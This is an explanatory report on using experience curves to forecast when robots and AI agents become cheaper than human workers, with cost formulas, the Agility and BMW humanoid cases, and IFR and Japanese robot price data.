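# Using experience curves to forecast when AI and robots become cheaper than human workers

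## What an experience curve is and what it is asked to predict

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. In its usual form, the cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern is also called Wright's law, after the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. Engineers first used experience curves to plan aircraft production, and management consultants, energy agencies and economists later used them for forecasting.

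Some forecasters now use experience curves to predict when an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a robot will do a piece of work for less than a human worker costs. They measure how fast the machine's cost has fallen, extend the line, and find where it drops below the wage. Whether this is a good argument depends on what the line measures and on what the forecaster concludes from the crossing.

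### From aircraft to whole industries

In 1936, Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a paper on the cost of airplanes. He plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence, and the graphs looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Labor per airplane fell by 20% with every doubling of output, according to *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011). The costs of purchased parts and raw materials also followed straight lines, but with different slopes.

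Wright had little data on which to base a law. One of his series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40, as Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*. Mishina also suspects that Wright did not much care whether the horizontal axis showed cumulative production or the rate of output. Factories finished so few airplanes that a monthly rate was hard to measure, but Wright did have each airplane's sequence number. Thompson (2012) reports in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that military procurement had already drawn on the idea for at least a decade, and that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. That caution was sensible, because Wright attributed the falling cost not only to practice but also to better tooling and the spreading of set-up time over more airplanes.

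The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, extended the idea from labor hours in one plant to total costs and prices in whole industries. Henderson, its founder, gives the history in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. BCG compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume and found that some prices, after inflation, fell steadily by about 25% each time that volume doubled. In 1966 it named this pattern the experience curve to distinguish it from the older learning curve for direct labor. The new curve was meant to cover every cost of getting the product to its user, including research and advertising.

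That is a much bigger claim than Wright's, which was about roughly the same people building roughly the same airplane in one plant. Across an industry, costs also fall because new designs replace old ones and cheap producers take business from expensive ones, and an industry-wide curve includes these savings in the effect of experience. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) uses data on 4,405 rocket launches since 1960. The cost of lifting a kilogram to orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload across the industry, but by only about 6% within a single family of rockets. A forecaster who applied an industry-wide rate to one model of robot could overestimate its fall in cost by a similar margin.

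Henderson thought the effect could be found in "any business, any industry, any cost element, anywhere". That claim is too strong, and the evidence for it was largely BCG's work with its own clients. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* states that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Even where researchers have fitted curves, the rates differ widely. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), reproduces a survey of 108 cases from manufacturing firms. The average fall was 18% per doubling, but the cases ranged from a fall of about 45% to a rise of 7 or 8%. Forecasters therefore can't safely borrow a default rate for AI or robots and have to measure it.

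### The formula

The experience curve has two constants:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^w

Here a is the cost of the first unit and w is a negative number that sets how steeply cost falls. If cumulative production doubles, the cost changes by a factor of 2^w, whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls per doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^w

Wright's 20% corresponds to a w of about −0.32, since 2^−0.32 is about 0.80. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with slope w, so analysts plot these curves on logarithmic scales and estimate w by fitting a line. Cost engineers still use the formula in this form. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for instance, applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants.

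Studies can be hard to compare because they use different measures of cost. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US government auditor's guidance on cost estimates, explains that Wright's version uses the average cost of all units so far. Other versions use the cost of the latest unit, which is the cost that matters to an employer deciding whether to buy the next robot. Over a long production run the two lines are parallel, so the learning rate is the same, but with a w of −0.32 the latest unit costs only about 68% of the average.

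The table shows how cost falls at a learning rate of 20%, starting from 1,000 units and a cost of 100. The last two columns show how long each step takes, first for a factory with steady output and then for an industry whose cumulative production doubles every two years.

| Cumulative production | Unit cost | Years elapsed, at 1,000 units a year | Years elapsed, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
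| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 64 | 3 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 7 | 6 |

Three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. They do not cut it by 60%, because each 20% comes off a smaller number.

### Doublings and years

At steady output, the first doubling in the table takes one year, the next takes two and the one after that takes four. The learning rate stays the same, but each doubling requires twice as much production as the last. The IEA illustrates this with solar modules, whose price fell by 18% per doubling of cumulative sales between 1976 and 1992. An 18% fall required only 1 more megawatt of sales when the industry had sold 1 megawatt, but another 100 megawatts once it had sold 100.

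When annual output is constant, cost falls more slowly each year. After ten years, one more year of output adds 10% to cumulative production, which lowers the cost by about 3% at a 20% learning rate. After forty years, one more year lowers it by about 0.8%. BCG concluded in 1968 that the yearly fall in cost shrinks toward zero if production does not grow, but stays about the same if cumulative production grows by a constant percentage.

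In a time trend, by contrast, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. Forecasters sometimes call this the generalized Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

Experience curves and time trends are hard to tell apart in past data. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year and the learning rate is 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and an analyst who never looked at production could describe that fall equally well as a time trend. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) checked it on 62 technologies and found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one, so the two methods gave forecasts of nearly the same quality.

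The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts when growth changes. If growth in the example rises from 25% to 50% a year, the experience curve implies that costs will fall by 12% a year, while the time trend still implies 7%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, describe a time trend as predicting the cost at a given date and an experience curve as predicting the cost at a given amount of experience.

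This matters a great deal for anyone who wants a date. The IEA estimated in 2000 that solar modules would compete with fossil fuels once cumulative production reached about 200 gigawatts. If the market kept growing at 15% a year, that would happen around 2025. If growth doubled, it would happen around 2015. The curve was the same in both cases, and the ten years between the two dates came entirely from the assumption about growth. A date from an experience curve always contains a second forecast, of production, and it is often the shakier one. (It also assumes that production causes the fall in cost, which is a separate dispute.)

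### Cost and price

Wright counted labor as well as cost, while BCG wrote about cost but often had only price data. Labor, cost and price can move very differently, even for a single product.

Boeing built the B-17 bomber in Seattle during the Second World War. Mishina reports that the direct labor needed for an airframe fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell only 40%, from $242,200 for the first B-17E to $144,824 by the time the last B-17G left the plant. Materials made up most of an airplane's total cost, which limited how much a fall in labor hours could lower the total. Boeing also kept improving the airplane, so the two prices are not for quite the same product. A quality-adjusted price corrects for such improvements.

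Profit margins widen the gap between cost and price. In BCG's account, which the IEA follows, a new product passes through four phases. The first seller prices below cost to create a market. Later its costs fall but it keeps the price high, which lets less efficient rivals in. Competition then forces the price down, and for a while it falls faster than cost, typically by about 40% per doubling. Finally, price and cost fall at the same rate. Solar module prices roughly followed the last three phases between 1976 and 1996, falling by 16% per doubling, then by 47%, then by 21%. An analyst who measured only the middle period would have found a learning rate that no producer could have sustained.

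*The Experience Curve—Reviewed* (1974), an essay in BCG's Perspectives series, gives examples of both patterns. The prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits tracked costs, while the prices of gas ranges and PVC plastic stayed nearly flat for a time and then dropped.

For machine labor, the seller's price is part of the employer's cost, so price is the right thing to compare with a wage. But judging whether the price will last requires some knowledge of the seller's own cost. If a vendor is selling robots at a loss to win customers, a robot may be cheaper than a worker one year and more expensive the next.

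### Three events that forecasts run together

A machine can become cheaper than a person for some task without employers replacing workers with machines, and employers can replace workers without wages falling. Forecasters of machine labor tend to treat these three events as one.

An experience curve directly describes only how the machine's cost falls. The cost ratio is the machine's cost for a task divided by the human's cost for the same task. The crossing date is when this ratio drops below one for a given task and place. The task and place matter because a robot that does an hour's worth of packing for $12 is cheaper than a worker who costs $25 but more expensive than one who costs $4, and it may be no use for the rest of either worker's job.

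Employers decide whether to replace workers with a machine, and they may have to rearrange the work around it first. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says that people need time to fit AI into their workflows and that effects on productivity and revenue take time to appear. An employer may also keep the whole staff and produce more. Wages depend on what other work people can do and how much of it employers want, and a cheaper machine can raise or lower them.

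So a chart showing a machine's price falling below the minimum wage is evidence of a crossing for the tasks the machine can do, but not yet evidence about jobs or pay.

### Measures of AI

Forecasters can count robots by the unit, but AI software doesn't come in units, so they use other measures for it. Running a trained AI model to produce output, called inference, uses computing power every time, so the price of inference is the closest thing AI has to a unit cost.

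A capability benchmark is a standard test of what an AI system can do, such as a set of programming problems. Benchmark results usually include a score but not the cost of achieving it. According to Transformer, developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real applications.

The time horizon is a benchmark result expressed in working time. In the version used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, it is the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs are messier than the test tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant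 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### The order of the forecast

To forecast the crossing date, when a machine becomes cheaper than a human worker, a forecaster has to start with everything spent to get an acceptable result from the machine, per hour of human work it replaces. The next step is to measure how fast that cost has fallen, separately for robots, the chips and batteries inside them, and AI inference. Only then can the forecaster extend the trend, with an assumption about future production and an honest margin of error. The forecaster then checks whether an experience curve suits the system at all, which is doubtful for software, and whether capability benchmarks would give a better date. How employers respond and how wages change after the crossing are questions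 for labor economics, and they come last.

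## Working out what machine labor costs per unit of finished work

Employers pay workers by the hour, but they pay for a robot as a machine and for an AI model by the token, a fragment of text that may not be useful. To compare the price of a robot or a token with a wage, a forecaster has to work out how much finished work the buyer gets and what else the buyer must spend to get it.

Mistakes in calculating what machine labor costs can outweigh any mistake about the learning rate. Minevich points out in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (2026) that published costs for humanoid robots range from $2 to more than $35 an hour. At a learning rate of 20%, robot makers would need to double cumulative production about 13 times to cut the cost from $35 to $2. Much of the gap comes from differences in what people chose to count, rather than from progress in robotics.

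### The robot formula

For a robot, the cost per unit of finished work is:

(hardware + installation + energy and maintenance + software + supervision) ÷ (relative speed × share of acceptable results)

Every term in the first bracket is in dollars per hour that the robot runs. Hardware is the purchase price, with any interest, divided by the hours the robot works before its owner replaces it. A robot that works one shift a day costs as much to buy as one that works three, so its lifetime is counted in hours rather than years. Installation is spread over the same hours and can include changes to the building. BMW, for example, added barriers and partitions and improved the hall's 5G coverage for a trial of humanoids at its plant in South Carolina, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Supervision is the pay of the people who watch, restart and repair the robots, divided by the number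 of robots each of them looks after.

The second bracket converts robot hours into human hours. Relative speed is the robot's output per hour divided by a person's, and the share of acceptable results is the fraction that nobody has to redo. A robot that works at half human speed and gets 90% of its results right does as much in an hour as a person does in 0.45 hours, so the employer pays for about 2.2 robot hours to replace one human hour. The formula counts only the time wasted on a bad result, so if a crooked part stops a welding line, the employer should add the cost of the stoppage.

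The next table shows an example with invented but plausible numbers, leaving out installation costs and assuming that every result is acceptable.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware: $35,000 over 20,000 hours | $1.75 |
| Energy, upkeep and software | $1.00 |
| Supervision: one $40-an-hour technician per ten robots | $4.00 |
| Total per robot hour | $6.75 |
| Total per human-equivalent hour, at half human speed | $13.50 |

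Hardware makes up only about a quarter of the total, so cheaper hardware does not help much. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 20% cheaper | $12.80 | −5% |
| Hardware free | $10.00 | −26% |
| One technician per twenty robots | $9.50 | −30% |
| Robot works at full human speed | $6.75 | −50% |
| Robot lasts only 10,000 hours | $17.00 | +26% |

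If robot hardware has a learning rate of 20%, the whole industry has to double its cumulative production to achieve the 5% cost reduction in the first row. A forecaster who applied the 20% to the full $13.50 would expect the cost to fall about four times as fast as it does.

Speed can change much more quickly than that. Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, put six robots to work on parcels in a China Post center in Shenzhen. The robots had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests but managed only about 100 on site, according to *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The light was poor, and the parcels included soft bags and odd shapes that were not in the tests. After half a year of tuning, the robots reached about 1,200 an hour, while the human workers averaged a little over 1,000. If the cost per robot hour stayed the same, the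 cost per parcel fell by more than 90%. But engineers spent those months adjusting equipment by day and rescuing stalled robots by night, and nobody has published what their time cost.

### The AI-agent formula

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps. The employer has no machine to buy. Instead the employer pays for inference each time the agent tries, and then a person or another program has to check the result. The cost of one finished task is:

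(cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate + cost of undetected errors

Dividing this by the hours a person would need for the task gives the cost per human-equivalent hour.

The formula includes the success rate because the employer pays for failed attempts too. If the employer reruns the agent until a result passes, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds 20% of the time needs five. Each attempt also needs its own check. The last term is the share of accepted results that are wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong result.

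Suppose a task takes a $60-an-hour employee one hour. One attempt by the agent costs $2 in inference, checking it takes the employee ten minutes ($10), and half of the attempts succeed, so an accepted result costs $24. If 2% of accepted results are wrong and each costs $200 to fix, undetected errors add $4, for a total of $28. Halving the price of inference lowers the total only to $26, whereas halving the checking time lowers it to $18. The price of inference would matter more for a long task on which the agent uses hundreds of dollars of it.

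This formula flatters the agent in one respect. It supposes that a second attempt has the same chance as the first, but some tasks are simply beyond a given agent, and it will fail them however often it tries. A cautious employer might allow one attempt and give the failures to a person. The cost, before undetected errors, is then:

cost per attempt + cost of checking + (1 − success rate) × human cost

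In the example this comes to $42, still less than $60. Under this rule, the agent is worth trying whenever its success rate is higher than the cost of an attempt and a check divided by the human's cost, here $12 ÷ $60, or 20%. So an agent that fails most of the time can still save money if failures are cheap to spot.

Undetected errors can settle the matter by themselves. If a wrong result cost $5,000 instead of $200, a 2% rate would add $100 to every task, and no fall in the price of inference could make the agent cheaper than the employee. (Employees make undetected errors as well, so the fair figure is the agent's errors minus theirs.)

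### What the worker costs

The human side of the cost ratio is full compensation, which is the wage plus payroll taxes, insurance, pension contributions and paid leave. It should be measured per hour worked, not per hour paid. An employee who is paid for 2,080 hours a year but is away for 200 of them costs about 11% more per hour worked than per hour paid.

*Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture investor's analysis of the robot maker's accounts, starts from official US statistics, which put the median wage for hand laborers and material movers at $18.38 an hour in May 2025. Payroll tax and benefits, or the 40 to 55% that a staffing agency adds, bring the employer's cost to roughly $24 to $28. Agility itself, which has an interest in a high figure because it sells robots, uses $30.50. Estimates of human labor cost can therefore differ by about a quarter even for one kind of work in one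 country.

Pay differs far more between countries. Where full compensation is $4 an hour, the robot in the example, at $13.50 per human-equivalent hour, has a cost ratio of about 3.4. That ratio somewhat overstates the robot's cost, because technicians are also paid less in a low-wage country. With a technician at $6 an hour instead of $40, the robot costs $6.70 per human-equivalent hour, still more than the worker's $4.

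Occupation matters in the same way. An agent that costs $28 per human-equivalent hour saves nothing against a warehouse worker at $28 but costs less than half as much as the $60 employee. This is one reason machines with high running costs may undercut office workers before cheap machines undercut packers.

### A robot with a published price

Agility gives the most detailed public prices for a humanoid. Its robot, Digit, moves plastic totes in warehouses and factories, and the company set out a cost model for the next version in a stock-market filing in September 2026. Crowe (2026) reports the terms in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. A customer can buy a Digit for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or lease one for $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for deployment. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes,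 buying costs $400,000 in total and leasing costs $535,000.

Dividing these totals by the hours worked gives an hourly cost that depends heavily on the schedule. The last two columns show the results if it takes two robots to do the work of one person.

| Hours a week | Bought, per robot hour | Leased, per robot hour | Bought, at half human output | Leased, at half human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
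| 40 | $38 | $51 | $77 | $103 |
| 80 | $19 | $26 | $38 | $51 |
| 120 | $13 | $17 | $26 | $34 |

According to Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, a leased Digit costs less than Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for a human worker only if it runs for about 68 hours a week or more. Many warehouses don't run that long, particularly outside the busy season. The comparison also assumes that Digit does as much work in an hour as a person, but Rojas notes that Agility has not published how many totes Digit moves per hour.

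The half-output columns are supported by the bank JPMorgan's estimate, reported by Minevich, that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. JPMorgan also puts the cost of a humanoid at $10 to $12 an hour, which implies $20 to $24 per human-equivalent hour. At half human output, the leased robot costs more than the $30.50 worker even at 120 hours a week. The purchased robot costs less, at $26, but neither total includes the customer's own supervisors. One $40 technician per ten robots would raise the $26 to about $34, which is more than the worker costs.

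Agility also tells investors that a buyer earns back the price of the robot in about 1.1 years. According to 虎嗅网, the company gets this figure by assuming that a Digit works 120 hours a week and replaces a worker who costs $30.50 an hour for all of that time. This saves about $190,000 a year, close to the $200,000 price of the robot alone. The calculation leaves out deployment and upkeep, which lengthen the payback to about 1.4 years, or nearly four if the robot does half as much work as a human. Agility's five-year savings estimate also assumes that the worker's cost rises by 5% a year, which adds about a tenth to the value of the labor replaced.

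Few customers have paid these prices. Sankar found one sale price in the filing, $210,000 each for five robots, and the buyer was an investor in Agility. The revenue line that includes leases was $213,349 in 2025, equal to 25 months' rent for one robot. Agility had an operating loss of about $140 million that year. It also wrote down its equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million, which Sankar takes as a sign that older robots are going out of use in less than five years. If so, the hardware and deployment costs per hour are higher than in the table.

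### Three cheaper forecasts

Forecasters have published much lower figures than Agility's. Seba, Dorr and Libby, in *Near-zero cost labor*, put humanoid labor at $2 to $10 an hour in 2025 and expect the cost to fall at least tenfold every eight years. They write for RethinkX, a group that predicts technological disruptions with a framework named after Seba, so its reputation depends on the outcome. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) estimates about $2. Roland Berger is a consultancy, and its study urges manufacturers and their suppliers, who are potential clients, to move early. William Blair, an investment bank writing for investors, thinks the cost could drop below $10 by the early 2030s.

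| Source | Cost per hour | Cost of the robot | Working life | Speed | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seba and colleagues | $2–10 in 2025 | $40,000–200,000, including running costs | 7,000 hours a year for three years | Productive in every hour | None |
| Roland Berger | About $2 | $20,000–30,000, at 2035 prices | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| William Blair | Under $10 by the early 2030s | $20,000–30,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

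Seba and colleagues get their range of $2 to $10 an hour by dividing $40,000 and $200,000 by about 20,000 hours. This is a cost per robot hour, and it equals the cost per human-equivalent hour only if the robot matches a person and needs no supervisor. With the technician and the half speed from the illustrative example, the range becomes $12 to $28, and the upper end is no cheaper than an American warehouse worker. Seven thousand hours a year would also be hard to achieve, since the robot would have to run 80% of the time, day and night. Roland Berger reports that current humanoids run for two to eight hours on a charge and that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. Swappable batteries would help with the short running time, as Seba and colleagues say, but not with the wear on the hands.

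The tenfold fall every eight years, or 25% a year, is a time trend, not an experience curve. Seba and colleagues call the figure a rough estimate, and they made it before anyone had deployed humanoids in significant numbers.

RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) gives a labor cost of 25 cents an hour for a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years. The arithmetic is right, and the page lists downtime, integration and energy as additional costs. But at that price the hardware would be a small part of the total, since one technician per ten robots would add sixteen times as much to each robot's hourly cost. The same page puts robot rental at roughly $10 to $30 an hour, well above most of the range RethinkX gave for 2025.

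Roland Berger does not itemize its $2. According to Minevich, it covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the purchase or lease of the robot. Critics are right that this omission matters at today's prices, but at the study's 2035 price of $30,000, spread over 20,000 hours, the purchase adds only $1.50 an hour. Leaving out speed and supervision matters more. Including the purchase, the technician and the robot's half speed raises the $2 to $15. Roland Berger advises companies to prepare workers for supervision and for handling exceptions, so it evidently expects someone to watch the robots.

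William Blair's figure is the most believable of the three, although it comes with the least explanation. With the other costs from the illustrative example, a $25,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs $6.25 per robot hour. Its cost would fall below $10 per human-equivalent hour once it did a little over 60% of the work a person does in an hour. Once a robot costs $25,000, doubling its productivity saves far more than lowering its price, so these figures don't support William Blair's claim that the business case "depends on one thing: lowering unit costs".

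### The BMW pilot

None of these forecasts uses records from a working robot. The best-known public record comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the start-up Figure AI ran its Figure 02 robot in 2025. The robot lifted sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for conventional industrial robots to weld. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Torka reports in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* that over ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s.

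Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the robot's performance targets. The robot was meant to complete a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load three parts. In each shift, it was meant to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, without needing to be paused or reset. Figure does not report how often the robot met these targets or how many interventions it needed, but it names the forearm as the robot component that failed most often.

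The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, and 1,250 hours divided by 30,000 is 150 seconds a cycle. The robot therefore averaged only about 56% of the target rate. It may have spent some of those hours waiting for the line or running tests, so it wasn't necessarily slow while working, but an employer pays for a robot's waiting time too.

The pilot provides even less evidence about a robot's working life. Two robots shared the 1,250 hours, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), and Figure then retired the model. The robots averaged 625 hours each, about 3% of the 20,000 hours in the illustrative example.

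Both companies had reasons to make the trial look good, and their accounts have not always matched. In early 2025 Figure's chief executive wrote of a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" at BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was practicing one task outside production hours and moved to live production only later. Neither company had disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders cannot calculate what an hour of the robot's work cost.

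BMW has continued with humanoids at Spartanburg and Leipzig. In Spartanburg, Figure's next model is to sort parts into the order the assembly line needs, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The Leipzig plant uses AEON, a wheeled robot from Hexagon. BMW's announcements give no price for either robot. As of September 2026, 虎嗅网 found no company that had published costs, working hours, human interventions and savings together for a single humanoid project.

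## Measured learning rates for industrial and humanoid robots

Measuring a learning rate for robots requires data on their past costs and cumulative production. Researchers usually take both from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association. Its statistics cover industrial robots, meaning programmable arms with at least three axes, such as those that weld car bodies. The data on humanoids are much worse and go back only a few years.

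### How IFR counts robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) collects its data for robot makers, but economists use it too because no other source is as complete. Suppliers report how many robots they installed or shipped each year, and national associations fill in for companies that don't report (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021, *Tracking the Rise of Robots*). IFR estimates the number of robots in use rather than counting them. For every country except Japan, it adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that owners scrap each robot after exactly twelve years.

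Traditional robots may last longer than twelve years. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, mentions an older study that suggested about 15. Cheap robots probably don't last twelve years, and Müller expects the low-cost models of recent years to last less than five. A shorter life can outweigh a lower price. A robot that costs half as much but lasts five years instead of twelve is 20% more expensive per year of use.

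The total number of robots ever made is partly a guess, because IFR's database begins in 1993, three decades after the first industrial robots. IFR's figures imply that factories installed about 2 million robots in the ten years to 2017. If they had installed another 1 to 2 million before that, cumulative production was 3 to 4 million at the end of 2017. Factories installed about 3.9 million more from 2018 to 2025, counting Müller's figures up to 2024 and adding 2025. Cumulative production has therefore doubled only about once in eight years, which provides very little data for measuring a learning rate.

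### What the average price leaves out

The IFR calculates a country's average robot price by dividing the total value of sales by the number of robots. A large welding robot and a small arm that picks up circuit boards count as one robot each. If buyers switch to smaller robots, the average falls even when no model has become cheaper. Jurkat and colleagues report that this has happened in recent years.

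The price also covers only the robot itself, which IFR puts at roughly a third of the cost of a working system. The rest is spent on computers, software and the equipment around the robot. If the robot has a learning rate of 20% and nothing else gets cheaper, the cost of the system falls by less than 7% per doubling.

Jurkat and colleagues list average prices from 1990 to 2019, not adjusted for inflation. The table shows the change in the average price from different starting years to 2019.

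| Starting year | Germany | North America | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −50% | −53% | No data |
| 2001 | +7% | −35% | No data |
| 2009 | −41% | −18% | −50% |
| 2010 | −15% | −15% | −29% |

The German price fall shrinks by more than half if the series starts in 2010 instead of 2009. Germany's average price jumped by about a quarter in 2009, a recession year, and dropped by almost a third the next year. If cumulative production grew about 2.5-fold over the following decade, Germany's learning rate is 33% with a 2009 start and 11% with a 2010 start. For China, the corresponding rates are 41% and 22%.

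Exchange rates add more noise. About 90% of robot makers come from Europe and Japan, so a weaker dollar raises robot prices in dollars even if production costs stay the same. Italy's average robot price rose from about $63,000 in 2000 to $173,000 in 2008, but that isn't good evidence that manufacturers became worse at making robots.

### The quality-adjusted index

Robots also became faster and more accurate, and IFR tried to correct for this with a quality-adjusted price index for 1990 to 2005. Each year, five multinational manufacturers supplied list prices and technical characteristics for two clearly defined models.

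To estimate what a robot with 2005 characteristics would have cost in each earlier year, IFR divided each robot into three parts. The control unit had a weight of 20%, and IFR assumed that its price followed the US producer price of computers. Casings and steel structures, which hardly change, had a weight of 40%. The remaining 40% went to mechanical parts that do change, such as arms and drives. For these, IFR tracked how much the robot could lift, how accurately it repeated a movement, how fast its axes turned and how far it reached, and assumed that the cost of the parts rose in proportion to the improvement.

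Without quality adjustment, robot prices fell by 40 to 60% between 1990 and 2005, depending on the country. With it, they fell to about a quarter of their 1990 level or less. IFR also published a version with fixed exchange rates, which is the best one for measuring a learning rate. In that version, the price index fell from 100 to 53.5 without quality adjustment and to 22.1 with it.

The adjusted figure gives the 1990 cost of a robot that nobody sold in 1990. An employer who would have been happy with a 1990 robot could not buy one in 2005 for 22% of the old price. The assumption about mechanical parts is also strong, because a robot that is 10% more accurate does not necessarily do 10% more work. For a comparison with wages, the adjusted index probably exaggerates the fall in cost, and the unadjusted index probably understates it.

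Converting either fall into a learning rate requires the number of doublings between 1990 and 2005. IFR's series starts too late to provide that number, so the table shows the learning rates for three possible values.

| Doublings of cumulative production, 1990–2005 | Learning rate without quality adjustment | Learning rate with quality adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 78% |
| Two | 27% | 53% |
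| Three | 19% | 40% |

The choice of years also matters here, because the adjusted price fell by about 12% a year in the 1990s but by only about 4% a year from 2000 to 2005. IFR used one survey up to 1999 and another from 2001, which may explain some of the slowdown. IFR stopped producing the index after 2005, partly because it took so much work and partly because of antitrust and confidentiality rules on its use of company data.

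### Japan after 2005

*Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) uses Japanese data to track robot quality over a longer period, from 1990 to 2018. The Bank of Japan publishes a quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots, and dividing the Japan Robot Association's sales figures by its unit numbers gives an unadjusted price. The paper measures quality as the unadjusted price divided by the adjusted one. If the average price per robot falls 10% while the price of a robot of constant quality stays the same, quality must have fallen by about 10%.

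Thousands of unadjusted prices are difficult to reduce to a single figure. The association's tables split sales by the buyer's industry and by the robot's task, which gave 8,266 usable prices. Robots for measurement and inspection cost more than three times the average, while robots for tightening screws cost about a quarter of it. A few very expensive robots, or a shift from one kind of robot to another, can change the average substantially.

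Fujiwara and colleagues therefore tried three methods. First they calculated ordinary price indices using means and medians. Some versions kept only the middle 10% of price changes, to exclude extreme ones. Next they used a regression to estimate the yearly price change common to all kinds of robot, which removes the effect of shifts between kinds. Finally they estimated how a robot's share of total spending depends on its relative price, and solved for the overall price level that makes the shares add up to one. This method keeps the expensive robots and the shifts between kinds in the index.

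By all three methods, quality improved by about 1% a year in the 2000s, but in the 2010s it mostly got worse. Fujiwara and colleagues report that quality growth slowed by an average of 3.28 percentage points a year on the measures that play down outliers, and by 2.20 points on the broader ones. The 3.28 figure contains an error, because four of the six differences behind it do not match the growth rates in the same table. Recalculating them gives a slowdown of about 4.1 points. The third method gives much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the others, and one of its two versions shows quality growing slightly faster in the 2010s than before.

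The Bank of Japan's constant-quality price index for robots fell quickly in the 1990s, more slowly in the 2000s, and has stayed almost flat since 2010. The quality-adjusted learning rate for Japanese robots in the 2010s was therefore close to zero, even though factories around the world installed about 1.6 million robots between 2014 and 2018 alone. Buyers paid less per robot mainly because they were buying simpler robots.

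This finding depends heavily on whether the Bank of Japan adjusts robot prices correctly for quality, and the bank does not disclose its method in detail. If it overlooked improvements after 2010, Fujiwara and colleagues would have mistaken them for a decline in quality. The two datasets may also cover different robots, and the study does not account for software, where much of the recent progress in robotics has taken place. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt forecasts that extend the price falls of the 1990s into the 2020s.

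An employer saves money by switching from expensive robots to simple ones if the simple ones can do the job. But the employer can make that switch only once, so a learning rate that includes it will be too high for the years afterwards.

### ARK's forecast for 2025

The best-known forecast from a robot experience curve has now reached its target date. ARK Invest, an American fund manager that invests in robotics, published it in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) and updated it in January 2019. ARK put the learning rate at about 50%. It expected industrial robots to cost less than $11,000 in 2025 and annual sales to grow from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. According to ARK, BCG expected a price of roughly $24,000 because it thought material costs would slow the decline. ARK replied that 3D printing could cut material use by up to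 75%.

Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. ARK had forecast more than five times as many.

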